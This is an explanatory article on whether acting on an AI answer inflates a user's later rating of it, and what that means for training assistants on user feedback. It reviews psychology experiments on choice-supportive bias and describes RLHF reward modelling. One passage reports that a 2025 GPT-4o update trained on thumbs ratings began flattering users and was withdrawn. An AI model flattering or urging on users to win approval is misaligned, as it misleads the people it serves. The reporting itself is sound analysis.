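# Post-decision rationalization in user feedback on AI answers

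## How user feedback reaches a model and when a rating is given

Post-decision rationalization is a psychological tendency to judge an option more favourably because one has chosen it or acted on it, without any new evidence about its quality. It is relevant to AI assistants because developers train them partly on ratings from people, some of whom have already acted on the answer they are rating.

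A man who has not spoken to his brother for a year asks an assistant whether to send him a message about their quarrel. The assistant says yes and writes a draft. The man sends it and gives the answer a thumbs up before his brother has replied. The thumbs up might mean that the draft was good, or that the man has just sent it and doesn't want to think that was a mistake.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found users who had sent AI-drafted messages to romantic interests, relatives and ex-partners. Some immediately regretted sending them. The analysis identified such cases partly by users' expressions of regret, so it doesn't show how many senders were content.

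### Where the feedback comes from

Much of the feedback comes from annotators, people whom a developer or its contractor pays to judge answers. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes the usual set-up, in which an annotator reads a conversation, sees two candidate replies and marks which is better, often on a graded scale of five or eight points. Training usually uses only which reply was preferred, not how strongly. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents how OpenAI's contractors work. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of generated answers. A contractor who rates the draft to the brother will not be the one sending it. Annotators' choices do have a small effect on them when they judge every turn of a conversation, because it normally continues from the reply they picked.

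Users also rate answers, usually with a thumbs up or down under the reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and urge them on. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may train on thumbs ratings and stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user rates even one reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies receive one, often as the user ends a conversation warmly.

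None of these buttons specifies exactly what the user should rate. Tahaei (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed the feedback tools that companies offer and found that they were hard to discover and used unclear terminology. The few users who press a thumb are probably judging different things, such as whether the reply was correct, whether it was kind, or whether it worked.

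Other signals involve no rating. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes turning acceptances and rejections of those suggestions directly into training reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor converts users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into reward and can ship a new version every five hours. Cursor measures success partly by whether an edit persists in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's policy has been to train on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. The data include outputs that users accepted or modified, and their thumbs ratings.

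Researchers are trying to use even weaker signals. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) learns from the user's next message, which may show that the reply was wrong or missed an instruction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses clicks, copies and skips.

### From feedback to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce answers that people will probably prefer. The developer starts with a language model trained to predict text on a very large body of writing, and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each of many prompts, and annotators compare them. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score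 answers. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty often limits how far this stage can move the model from its starting point.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls the backbone of reward modelling:

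P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, it would not change if something made raters like both answers more by the same amount, but extra fondness for one answer raises that answer's score.

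The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two answers' scores, but a thumbs up rates only one answer. Han and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would get a Love reaction, and used that estimate as one of several rewards. The helpfulness reward, which came from annotators' comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula, had a weight of 0.7. The safety reward had a weight of 0.3, and the Love reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version of the model.

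Cursor's Tab doesn't use a reward model. In the simplified reward scheme that Jackson and colleagues give, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by showing a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward doesn't depend on whether the accepted code later worked.

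It is hard to say how much users' ratings influence any current assistant. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications of good behaviour, though human feedback still plays a central role. Industrial RLHF is closed, as Lambert points out, so outsiders cannot trace a particular model behaviour to the data that produced it.

### When the rating falls

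The man in the example read the answer, decided to send the draft, sent it, and will at some point learn how his brother took it. He could have rated the answer at any point after reading it, and the name of the rating depends on when he gave it. A pre-action rating is one he gives after reading and before deciding whether to act. A post-action rating comes after he has decided or acted and before he knows the result. A hindsight rating comes after he knows the result.

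| Signal | Usual place on the timeline |
|---|---|
| Annotator's comparison | After reading; the annotator normally never acts |
| Accepted code suggestion | The decision itself |
| Edit that stays in the codebase | After acting, often after the code has run |
| User's next message | Any point after reading |
| Thumbs or Love reaction | Any point after reading, and the click does not show which |

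For code, the time between an answer and the feedback on it can be short. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect longer waits as agents take on longer tasks and users judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. A user who asks for help with a message to an estranged brother may not see the result for weeks, if ever.

It is hard to tell whether a thumbs rating came before or after the user acted on an answer. A developer can log when the user clicked, but not when he sent a message in another app. It may also be unclear which answer he was rating, since a thumb applies to an entire conversation in the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues used. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a criticism that concerns the timing of feedback as much as the use of thumbs.

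### What goes into a rating

It helps to write the rating of someone who acted on an answer as a sum of five parts:

rating = q + s + b + o + e

- q is quality as first judged: the average rating that all readers of the answer would give before acting.
- s is selection. People who act are not a random draw from the readers, and s is how far above that average they already stood.
- b is rationalization, the shift that comes from having chosen or acted and from nothing else.
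- o is outcome information, the shift that comes from learning what happened.
- e is noise, such as a passing mood or a slip of the finger.

A hypothetical example shows how selection, rationalization and outcome information combine in a rating. Suppose many people receive the same draft and, before acting on it, would rate it 4.5 out of 7 on average. Those who go on to send it would have rated it 5.5, so selection adds 1 point. Just after sending it they rate it 6, so rationalization adds 0.5. After receiving cold replies they rate it 4, so outcome information subtracts 2. An analyst who attributes the whole 1.5-point gap between the senders' 6 and the general 4.5 to rationalization overestimates its effect threefold. An analyst who has only the final 4 might conclude that acting on an answer makes people rate it lower.

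The sum is a simplification. A man who has talked himself into liking his message may read a curt reply as friendly, so that rationalization affects what looks like outcome information. q can also differ from the answer's true worth, since first impressions of advice can be wrong. Opinions also change on their own, and Lambert lists drift during and after labelling among the ways that real preferences violate the assumptions behind RLHF. A change in one person's rating from before the decision to after it therefore can't all be attributed to rationalization, even if he has learned nothing in between.

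A thumbs up records a positive rating but not the reason for it. A man who asked for a draft message to his brother may have pressed it because he liked the draft from the start, because he had just sent it, because his brother had already written back warmly, or out of politeness. Collecting more ratings does not solve this. Over a million ratings, the noise largely averages out, but the effects of selection, rationalization and outcome information remain, and the average alone does not show how large each one is. Separating them requires knowing what users thought of the answer beforehand, whether they acted on it, and what they had learned by the time they rated it.

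Statistical correction can deal with part of this. Wang and colleagues model an observed signal, such as a copied answer, as a product, Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user truly likes the answer and 0 if not, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback on it and 0 if not. An answer that nobody copied may therefore still be one that people liked. For instance, users copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy conversational replies, even ones they like. The method estimates both factors from the data, and it recovered users' preferences well in tests on simulated feedback. It corrects for uneven feedback, but it doesn't account for the possibility that acting on an answer changes how much the user likes it. If users give a thumbs up or down after they have acted on an answer, the method will count any rationalization in those ratings as true preference.

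### Three explanations for a high rating

Choice-supportive bias means remembering or judging a chosen option as better, and a rejected one as worse, than the facts warrant. The term doesn't specify a cause. One proposed cause is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, such as "I sent this" and "it was too harsh". People may reduce this discomfort by changing a judgment. Psychologists have tested this idea by having people rate items, choose between two and rate them again. Sunk effort is unrecoverable time or work spent on an answer. If the man had rewritten the draft six times before sending it, he might have had more to justify.

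One view is that acting on an answer inflates its rating because people defend their own decisions, so a model that learns from such ratings learns partly from those defences. Sceptics reply that users mostly act on answers they already liked, so those who acted would have rated the answers higher than other users even before acting. A third view is that acting teaches users what an answer was worth, so a developer who discounted their later ratings would be discarding the best-informed ones.

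## The view that acting on an answer raises its rating

Most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments that did not involve AI. People chose between toasters, horses or photographs, and soon afterwards thought more highly of the one they had chosen. Psychologists disagree about why. The main explanations are dissonance reduction, self-perception and biased memory, and they lead to different predictions about which ratings of AI answers will be too high.

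### Dissonance reduction

The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, he wrote that dissonance drives people to change an opinion or a behaviour, as hunger drives them to eat.

Suppose the man writing to his brother has two drafts, one warm and one brief, and sends the warm one. The brief draft's advantages and the warm draft's faults now conflict with what he did. Since he can't unsend the message, dissonance theory predicts that he will change his opinion of the drafts, thinking better of the warm one and worse of the brief one. The shift should be larger if he nearly sent the brief one, because he then has more advantages to explain away.

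### Self-perception

Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that discomfort isn't needed to explain these shifts. According to his self-perception theory, people often don't know directly how much they like something, so they infer it from their own behaviour, as they would for someone else. The man notices that he sent the draft and concludes that he must have thought it was good.

*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a similar idea. The model represents a person's taste as a point in a space of attributes, such as a message's length and warmth. The closer an option is to that point, the more likely the person is to choose it. Each choice then moves the point so that the person is more likely to make the same choice again. With two options, the choice probability has the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry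 formula, so people in this model learn their own tastes from their choices much as a reward model learns annotators' tastes. Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 choices between two types of product by someone who started out indifferent, and a few early chance choices grew into a strong preference for one type.

They also tested the idea on people. Participants chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs, and only later learned one of their chosen candidate's political beliefs. They then became more likely to agree with that belief, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. If AI users behave like this, acting on one answer could change how they rate other answers. For example, a man who sends a blunt draft written by an AI might rate blunt drafts higher afterward, even ones he doesn't send.

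### Biased memory

People may also misremember the options they chose between. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson asked 142 students to choose between two job candidates, each with four good features and four bad ones. Five minutes later, the students said whether each feature on a list belonged to the first candidate, the second or neither. Their answers favoured the candidate they had chosen by 0.22 standard deviations. In one of the tests that used roommates instead of job candidates, the figure was 0.44.

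The bias mostly concerned good features. In three of the five tests, it extended to features that neither option had. Those features can't have influenced the choice, so Mather and colleagues concluded that at least part of the bias arises when people try to remember. But a student who liked one candidate more, without having chosen anyone, might make the same mistakes, so these tests don't isolate the effect of choosing.

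Mather and Johnson (2000), in *Choice-supportive source monitoring*, had people make several choices and then review their feelings about them, review the details, or do something unrelated. Participants aged 64 to 83 remembered their chosen options too favourably in all three groups. Those aged 18 to 22 were equally biased after reviewing their feelings, but less biased in the other two groups.

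If memory is the cause, a thumbs up should be fairly accurate when the answer is still on the screen, because the user can reread it. A survey sent a week later would be less reliable. The wording could matter too, since asking users how they feel about an answer prompts the same kind of review that biased the younger participants.

### Brehm's free-choice experiment

Jack Brehm, whose thesis Festinger supervised, published the original free-choice experiment in 1956 in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*. He recruited 225 female students at the University of Minnesota for what he told them was consumer research. Each woman rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, most of them could choose one of two products. Brehm made some choices close, by offering two products the woman had rated about one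 point apart, and others easy, with a gap of about two and a half points. He boxed the chosen product and put it with her belongings so that she would believe it was hers.

The women then read research reports, each listing good and bad points of a product. For about half of those who had made a choice, the reports covered the two products they had chosen between. Finally, with the products out of sight, everyone rated all eight again. The table shows the average changes in rating, after Brehm corrected for the way high and low ratings tend to drift back towards the middle.

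| Situation | Chosen or given product | Rejected product | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close choice, no report on either product | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Easy choice, no report on either product | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close choice, reports on both products | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Easy choice, reports on both products | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Gift, no choice | 0.00 | – | – |

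In the first row, the two products started 0.96 points apart, so the gap nearly doubled, mostly because the rejected product's rating fell. If AI users behave similarly, the size of the error will depend on the form of the feedback. A thumbs up for the draft that the man sent can only reflect the rise in his opinion of that draft. If he compares it with the draft he rejected, his answer also reflects the fall in his opinion of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the two drafts' scores, so it includes both changes.

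The gift group's results suggest that owning a product isn't enough to raise its rating. Close choices changed ratings more than easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts, but the difference was statistically significant only among women who had read reports on both products.

Brehm also happened to have data on choices between similar products, such as a toaster and a sandwich grill. Of the eleven women who faced a close choice between similar products, only 27% shifted in the predicted direction, compared with 59% of the women whose close choice was between dissimilar products. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the theory, because a woman who picks the toaster over the grill gives up little that the toaster can't do. A user who picks one of two nearly identical AI drafts would also have little to justify.

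The experiment's weakness is that the women chose for themselves, so their choices may have revealed preferences that their first ratings had measured badly.

### Bets on races that have not been run

A user who has acted on an answer but doesn't yet know the result is in a similar position to someone who has bet on a race that hasn't started. In *The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions*, Brownstein (2003) describes a 1968 study in which Knox and Inkster asked bettors at a racetrack how likely their horse was to win. Bettors who had just placed their bet were more optimistic than those who were about to.

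This comparison removes most of the other influences on a rating. The race had not been run, so nobody knew the outcome. Both groups were betting on a horse they had picked, so it doesn't matter that people who bet on a horse think more of it than people who don't. That leaves rationalization as the most likely cause of the difference. The two groups were different people, though, and some of the least confident may have changed horses or walked away before reaching the window.

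In *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (1977), Walker, Arrowood and Younger repeated Knox and Inkster's racetrack study at the Canadian National Exhibition. They interviewed visitors just before or just after the visitors committed to playing a game of chance, and the results strongly supported Knox and Inkster's. Players of such games can't improve their forecast by thinking harder, which makes it less likely that the racetrack bettors had simply worked out something new about their horse.

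### Swapped photographs

In 2005, researchers at Lund University in Sweden showed participants two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most of the time, participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had just rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. They later found that the reasons people gave for swapped faces were about as specific, emotional and certain as their reasons for real choices.

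In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether the swap had a lasting effect. Forty people each chose from 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped three of each person's choices. Participants noticed 11% of the 120 swaps immediately and another 9% when they saw the second photograph. For a further 13%, they said only after the experiment that something had seemed odd.

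When there was no swap, participants rated the face they had chosen 1.49 points above the other on a 10-point scale. After a swap, they rated their original choice 0.35 points below the face they had rejected. When they then chose again from the same pairs, they picked the same face 93% of the time without a swap, 57% after a swap, and 44% after an unnoticed swap. At the end, they rated every face singly, in random order. This time they rated their original choices above the rejected faces in both conditions, by 0.2 points for swapped pairs and 1.2 points for the rest.

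The swap makes this better evidence than Brehm's experiment. A woman who chose the toaster in Brehm's experiment may have preferred it all along, even if her first rating didn't show it. In the photograph experiment, chance determined which face a participant believed she had chosen, and on swapped trials it was the one she had liked less. If choices only reflected existing tastes, the rejected face should have kept its low rating.

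Another possible explanation is that people liked the swapped face more because they had looked at it for longer. Johansson and colleagues tested this by having some participants look at the rejected photograph for ten seconds, with no pretence that they had chosen it. These participants kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had experienced a swap.

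Johansson and colleagues think self-perception explains their results better than dissonance does. In a related experiment, people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that an unnoticed swap caused no discomfort. If they are right, an AI user can overrate an answer after acting on it without feeling uneasy about the decision. Participants both believed in their choice and explained it, so the experiment could not separate the two effects. A feedback form that asks users to explain a thumbs up might therefore strengthen the opinion it is meant to record.

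Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway. The screen actually showed nonsense symbols, so participants could not use their preferences to choose. They still raised their ratings of the destination they believed they had chosen, but did not lower their ratings of the other. The effect was small, about 0.07 according to *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (Lee and Daunizeau, 2020), compared with 0.38 for ordinary choices in other studies by members of the same group. Part of the 0.38 was a statistical artefact.

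### After a purchase

Shoppers resemble AI users more closely than people judging photographs do, because their choices affect them afterwards. Hornsby and Love cite a study of 283,000 British consumers who became more likely to repeat a choice the more often they had already repeated it. Self-perception predicts this, but a shopper who has simply found a coffee he likes would behave the same way. Arad also found that people tend to repeat their choices, and attributes this to a more favourable attitude towards what they chose, but her experiments don't distinguish between possible causes of the change in attitude. A user who has sent one AI draft might similarly keep to it when the assistant offers a better one.

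Brehm expected the gap in ratings to grow more when women read reports on the products after choosing, because the reports' good points would help them justify their choice. The gap grew less among women who read about both products, by 0.79 points instead of 0.92 after close choices and by 0.11 instead of 0.62 after easy ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results don't support the idea that buyers use mixed information to raise their opinion of what they have bought. The reports also listed faults, which may be harder to ignore once a buyer knows about them.

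Buyer's remorse is most likely after an expensive purchase or a difficult choice between similar goods, and dissonance theory predicts the most rationalization in much the same cases. According to the theory, people feel pressure to justify a choice, but they don't always succeed. Some of the Claude users Sharma and colleagues identified regretted their AI-drafted messages immediately, so the average rating after a hard decision could combine inflated scores from some users with very low scores from others.

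### Shifts during the decision

Festinger believed that people weigh their options without systematic bias until they decide, and only then start to favour one. Brownstein tested this with 90 people who bet online on a simulated race between four horses, with extra tickets for a $200 lottery as the prize. They rated each horse's chances on a 15-point scale before they knew they would be betting, twice more while they were deciding, and again after the bet. Ratings of the horse they eventually bet on rose before the bet and rose further just after it, while ratings of the other horses barely changed. Brownstein argues that people gradually make their thoughts about a decision consistent, so a slight early preference grows.

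Lee and Daunizeau go further, arguing that much of the shift may come from the thinking people do while deciding. In their account, a hard choice makes people reconsider what each option is worth, and they choose once they feel confident enough. They had 65 people rate 108 snacks, choose between pairs of them, and then rate them again. People also reported how sure they were of each initial rating and how confident they were in each choice. If dissonance caused the shifts, they reasoned, the largest ones should follow choices made with little confidence. After allowing for the difficulty of the choice, they found that shifts were larger when people were more confident. Shifts were also larger for snacks whose value people had been unsure about at the start.

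Brain-imaging studies support this account, since brain activity during a choice predicts how far ratings will move. However, researchers have reduced the shift by stimulating parts of the brain after the choice. Lee and Daunizeau accept that some of the change may happen after the decision, but think earlier researchers overestimated how much.

This affects when a developer should ask for a rating. If the man has been leaning towards the warm draft for ten minutes, a rating he gives just before pressing send may already include much of the shift. A developer who wanted his first impression would have to ask as soon as he had read the draft. But if ten minutes of thought taught him which draft he preferred, the later rating is more accurate, and correcting it downwards would be a mistake. This argument doesn't apply to the swapped photographs, because the participants decided before the swap.

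### When the effect should be largest

If the view is right, ratings should be most inflated when a choice is close, free and irreversible, and its result is ambiguous. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Brehm's results give some support for the effect of close choices, and Lee and Daunizeau also found larger shifts when people had first rated the two snacks similarly. The evidence that the choice must be free comes mainly from the 30 people who received gifts in Brehm's study.

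The claim that irreversibility matters rests mostly on theory. Brehm tied up the box and the racetrack bettors had placed their bets, but neither study included a group who could easily change their minds. As for ambiguity, a clear failure reversed only part of the rise in Brownstein's experiment. People whose horse lost lowered their estimate of its chances, but still rated it higher than they had at the start.

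The message to the brother could meet all four conditions. The man had two good drafts, nobody told him to write, he can't take the message back, and his brother may reply only "Thanks, busy this week." By contrast, a programmer who accepts a code suggestion can usually delete it in a second, and if it fails a test, he can't easily persuade himself that it was good.

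## The view that users act on answers they already liked

Sceptics think the difference in ratings between users who acted on an answer and users who didn't comes mostly from selection rather than rationalization. If they are right, a high rating from someone who acted is an honest report of what that person already thought before acting. A developer would be wrong only to treat it as the opinion of everyone who read the answer.

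### An illustration with thumbs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same draft. Half of them find it good, and of these, 80% give it a thumbs up and 70% send it. The other half find it poor, and of these, 40% give it a thumbs up, perhaps out of politeness, and 20% send it. Sending it changes nobody's opinion.

| | Found it good | Found it poor | Total | Thumbs up |
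|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the draft | 350 | 100 | 450 | 320 (71%) |
| Did not send it | 150 | 400 | 550 | 280 (51%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

Without rationalization, the gap between senders and non-senders is 20 percentage points. If sending the draft also made people 5 points more likely to press thumbs up, the developer would see rates of 76% for senders and 51% for non-senders, and rationalization would account for only a fifth of the 25-point gap.

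A developer might try to solve this by asking for a rating before users act and comparing only those who gave the same one. Suppose everyone had also pressed thumbs up or thumbs down before deciding whether to send the draft, with the same probabilities as before. Of the 600 who pressed thumbs up, 320 would send the draft and 280 would not. Afterwards, 75% of those who sent it would press thumbs up again, compared with 57% of those who didn't. The gap is still 18 points because a single thumbs up is a crude measure of what a user thinks of the answer, and the decision to send the draft reveals more about it.

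The false effect came from selecting people by their first rating. Comparing all senders' ratings before and after they send the draft works better. In this example, 71% would have pressed thumbs up before sending and 71% afterwards, which correctly shows no change. This holds as long as a passing mood doesn't affect both the first rating and the decision to send.

### The flaw in the free-choice experiment

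Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that free-choice experiments such as Brehm's also select on first ratings. The experimenter finds two items that a person rated about equally and asks the person to choose between them. Chen and Risen's criticism assumes that ratings partly reflect what people like, that choices do too, and that ratings are not perfectly accurate. Few psychologists would dispute these assumptions.

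Suppose many people rate a warm draft and a brief draft 5 out of 7 each. Few of them like both equally. Half prefer the warm draft by one point and half prefer the brief one by one point, but their first ratings missed the difference. Each person then picks a draft, and 80% pick the one they prefer. When they rate the drafts again, the chosen draft will lead by 0.6 points on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1). Because the first ratings were equal, choosing appears to have created the gap, although nobody's preferences have changed.

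The same reasoning applies when researchers measure a later choice instead of a later rating. Chen and Risen discuss a 2007 study by Egan, Santos and Bloom in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected one and a third with the same rating. The children picked the rejected sticker 37% of the time. Egan and colleagues compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting the sticker had made the children like it less.

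But the right comparison is about 33%, not 50%. Call the stickers A, B and C, and suppose a child picks A over B. Three stickers can be ranked in six orders, and the child's choice makes three of them unlikely. C ranks above B in two of the three that remain (A-C-B and C-A-B, but not A-B-C), so a child whose tastes never changed would pick B over C only about a third of the time. Similarly, if a user rejects an AI draft and later prefers a newly generated one to it, that is weak evidence that rejecting the draft lowered his opinion of it.

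Adding a group that makes no choice doesn't solve the problem. On average, about a quarter of participants choose the item they had rated lower, and researchers usually dropped them from the choice group for that reason. They couldn't identify and drop the equivalent people from the group that made no choice. The choice group therefore contained only people whose choice had confirmed their first rating, and their favourites were bound to do better in the second rating.

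Chen and Risen tested their argument on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints and later ranked them again. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. Chen and Risen counted how many places the chosen print rose and how many the rejected print fell, and added the two. The total was 2.20 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for students who chose after it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The students who chose last could not have been justifying their choice when they re-ranked the prints, since they had not yet made it and did not know it was coming.

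In that experiment, students knew they would receive only one of the many prints they chose, so they may have had little to justify. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second experiment, in which 100 students expected to take home the print they picked. The totals were 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. If choosing had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If the difference is real, roughly half the movement in the first group came from choosing and half from existing preferences.

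Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the false effect always appears under their assumptions, even when the two items' first ratings differ. The proof assumes that an item that starts a point ahead will, on average, still be a point ahead the second time. But part of any lead in noisy ratings is luck, so leads tend to shrink. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, built a model that satisfies Chen and Risen's assumptions but in which chosen items can show no gain or even a loss. They also proved that the original claim holds when the first ratings are equal.

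Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that researchers should abandon the original design, but they argue that the flaw doesn't always favour the chosen item, so decades of results favouring that item still suggest that choosing changes preferences. This reassurance is limited because most free-choice experiments used items with similar first ratings, and the false effect appears most reliably when those ratings are equal.

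### A simulation with fixed preferences

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment on a computer, keeping every participant's true preferences fixed. Ten simulated participants rated 80 items from 1 to 10. Each rating was the item's true score plus random noise, rounded to a whole number. The program paired items with equal ratings, and the participants chose between them, usually picking the one with the higher true score. They then rated everything again, with fresh noise. Over 10,000 runs, the chosen items received higher second ratings on average than the rejected ones.

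The simulation also reproduced patterns that psychologists had attributed to dissonance. Ratings moved apart after close choices but barely changed after easy ones, because a choice between a well-liked item and a disliked one reveals little that the first ratings had not already shown. When both items were attractive, most of the change came from a drop in the rejected item's rating. Chance has usually raised high first ratings somewhat, so both items' ratings tend to fall the second time, and the rejected item's falls further because its true score is lower. Brehm corrected his results for the general tendency of high ratings to fall and low ones to rise, but that correction doesn't remove the difference between chosen and rejected items.

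This weakens the evidence that rationalization is strongest after close choices, since noise alone would produce the same pattern. Noise may also explain part of Lee and Daunizeau's finding that ratings shifted more for snacks whose value people had been unsure about. People who are unsure of an item's value probably rate it less accurately, so their choice reveals more about their preference that the first rating missed.

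Izuma and Murayama then varied the amount of noise. The false effect was largest when ratings were moderately noisy. With almost no noise, the first ratings already show what people prefer, and with a lot, the second ratings are too erratic to show anything. The effect also shrank as choices became more random. A finer rating scale doesn't remove it, so a developer could not avoid the problem by replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with a 100-point slider.

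They also estimated, from an earlier brain-imaging experiment, that the standard measure accounts for only about 28% of the variation between people in how much their preferences really change. A developer who picked out the users whose ratings rose most after a choice, as the ones most prone to rationalization, would be relying mostly on noise.

### Experiments that avoid the flaw

Researchers have since used several designs that separate the effect of choosing from the preferences people already had. Chen and Risen compared people who chose before the second rating with people who chose after it. Sharot made the choice uninformative by using holiday destinations that participants never saw. The experiment with swapped photographs works for a similar reason, because chance determined which choices the experimenter reversed.

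Izuma and Murayama combined four sets of results from such designs and found an average effect of d = 0.26. The d statistic expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. An earlier review of 18 studies, most of which had not dealt with the problem, put the effect at 0.61.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) found a higher average effect in a much larger review, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*: d = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using versions of the free-choice experiment designed to avoid the flaw. They found no evidence that journals' preference for positive results explained the effect. If two separate groups differed by this much, the average person in the choice group would show a larger shift than about 66%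 of the comparison group.

This is the best evidence against the view that selection explains everything, but it doesn't measure how many points acting on an AI answer adds to its rating, partly because the effect usually includes the fall in the rejected item's rating. The review's estimate also depends on how well each correction for selection worked. Izuma and Murayama argued that one design, which classes items as chosen or rejected after comparing each with a different item, can fail to remove all of the selection effect.

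There is less evidence about how long the effect lasts. Izuma and Murayama discuss a 2012 study by Sharot and colleagues that measured preferences immediately after a choice and again three years later. The effect was larger than in the comparison condition on the first day, but the study did not report a significant difference between the conditions after three years. The comparison was also imperfect, because people made the choices in one condition three years after those in the other, and the amount of noise may have changed in that time.

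Lee and Daunizeau argue that even a real change in ratings may come from thinking during the decision. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange highly because both taste good. He can't choose between them on taste, so he considers which is healthier and takes the orange. If he later rates the orange higher, he may be giving more weight to health than he did at first.

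Lee and Pezzulo cite an earlier analysis which found that ratings made after a choice were more informative about that choice than ratings made before it. If the two sets of ratings differed only because of noise, they should be equally informative. The result suggests that something else changed the ratings, which could have been the person's thinking before the choice or their defence of it afterwards.

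### A test with lotteries

Economists had their own doubts about the psychological evidence. They often infer what people want from what they buy, which would be misleading if buying something changed how much people wanted it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested for this effect with lotteries that paid real money.

One of their lotteries paid £3.60 with a probability of 56% and £1.20 otherwise. Participants first chose between this and an otherwise identical lottery with a top prize that was 20 pence lower for some participants and 20 pence higher for others. Almost everyone took the better lottery, so the experimenters could control whether a participant chose or rejected the £3.60 lottery without deceiving anyone. The choice revealed nothing about the participant's tastes except that he preferred more money to less.

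Participants later chose between the £3.60 lottery and one that paid £3.20 with a 62% probability and £1.40 otherwise. This was a trade-off because the new lottery had a lower top prize but a better chance of winning it. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had earlier chosen the £3.60 lottery should have picked it more often than those who had rejected it.

Participants picked the original lotteries about as often whether they had earlier chosen or rejected them. Each participant faced eight later pairs, and the analysis covered the 586 people who had always taken the better lottery in the first stage. On average, those who had chosen the original lotteries picked them again in 6.05 of the 8 pairs, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them and 6.06 for a group who had not seen them before. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned the study to have an 80% chance of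 detecting an effect of d = 0.2, half the size that Enisman and colleagues found. They also found no significant effect in the four hardest pairs, where a small change in preference was most likely to alter the choice.

The result is strong evidence that choosing something doesn't automatically make people want it more. It is weaker evidence about dissonance, because the lottery participants first turned down was worse in every respect, so they had no advantages to regret or explain away. Self-perception is also unlikely to operate here, since the extra 20 pence fully explains the choice and gives participants no reason to infer that they especially liked the lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that choices involving trade-offs might have a different effect.

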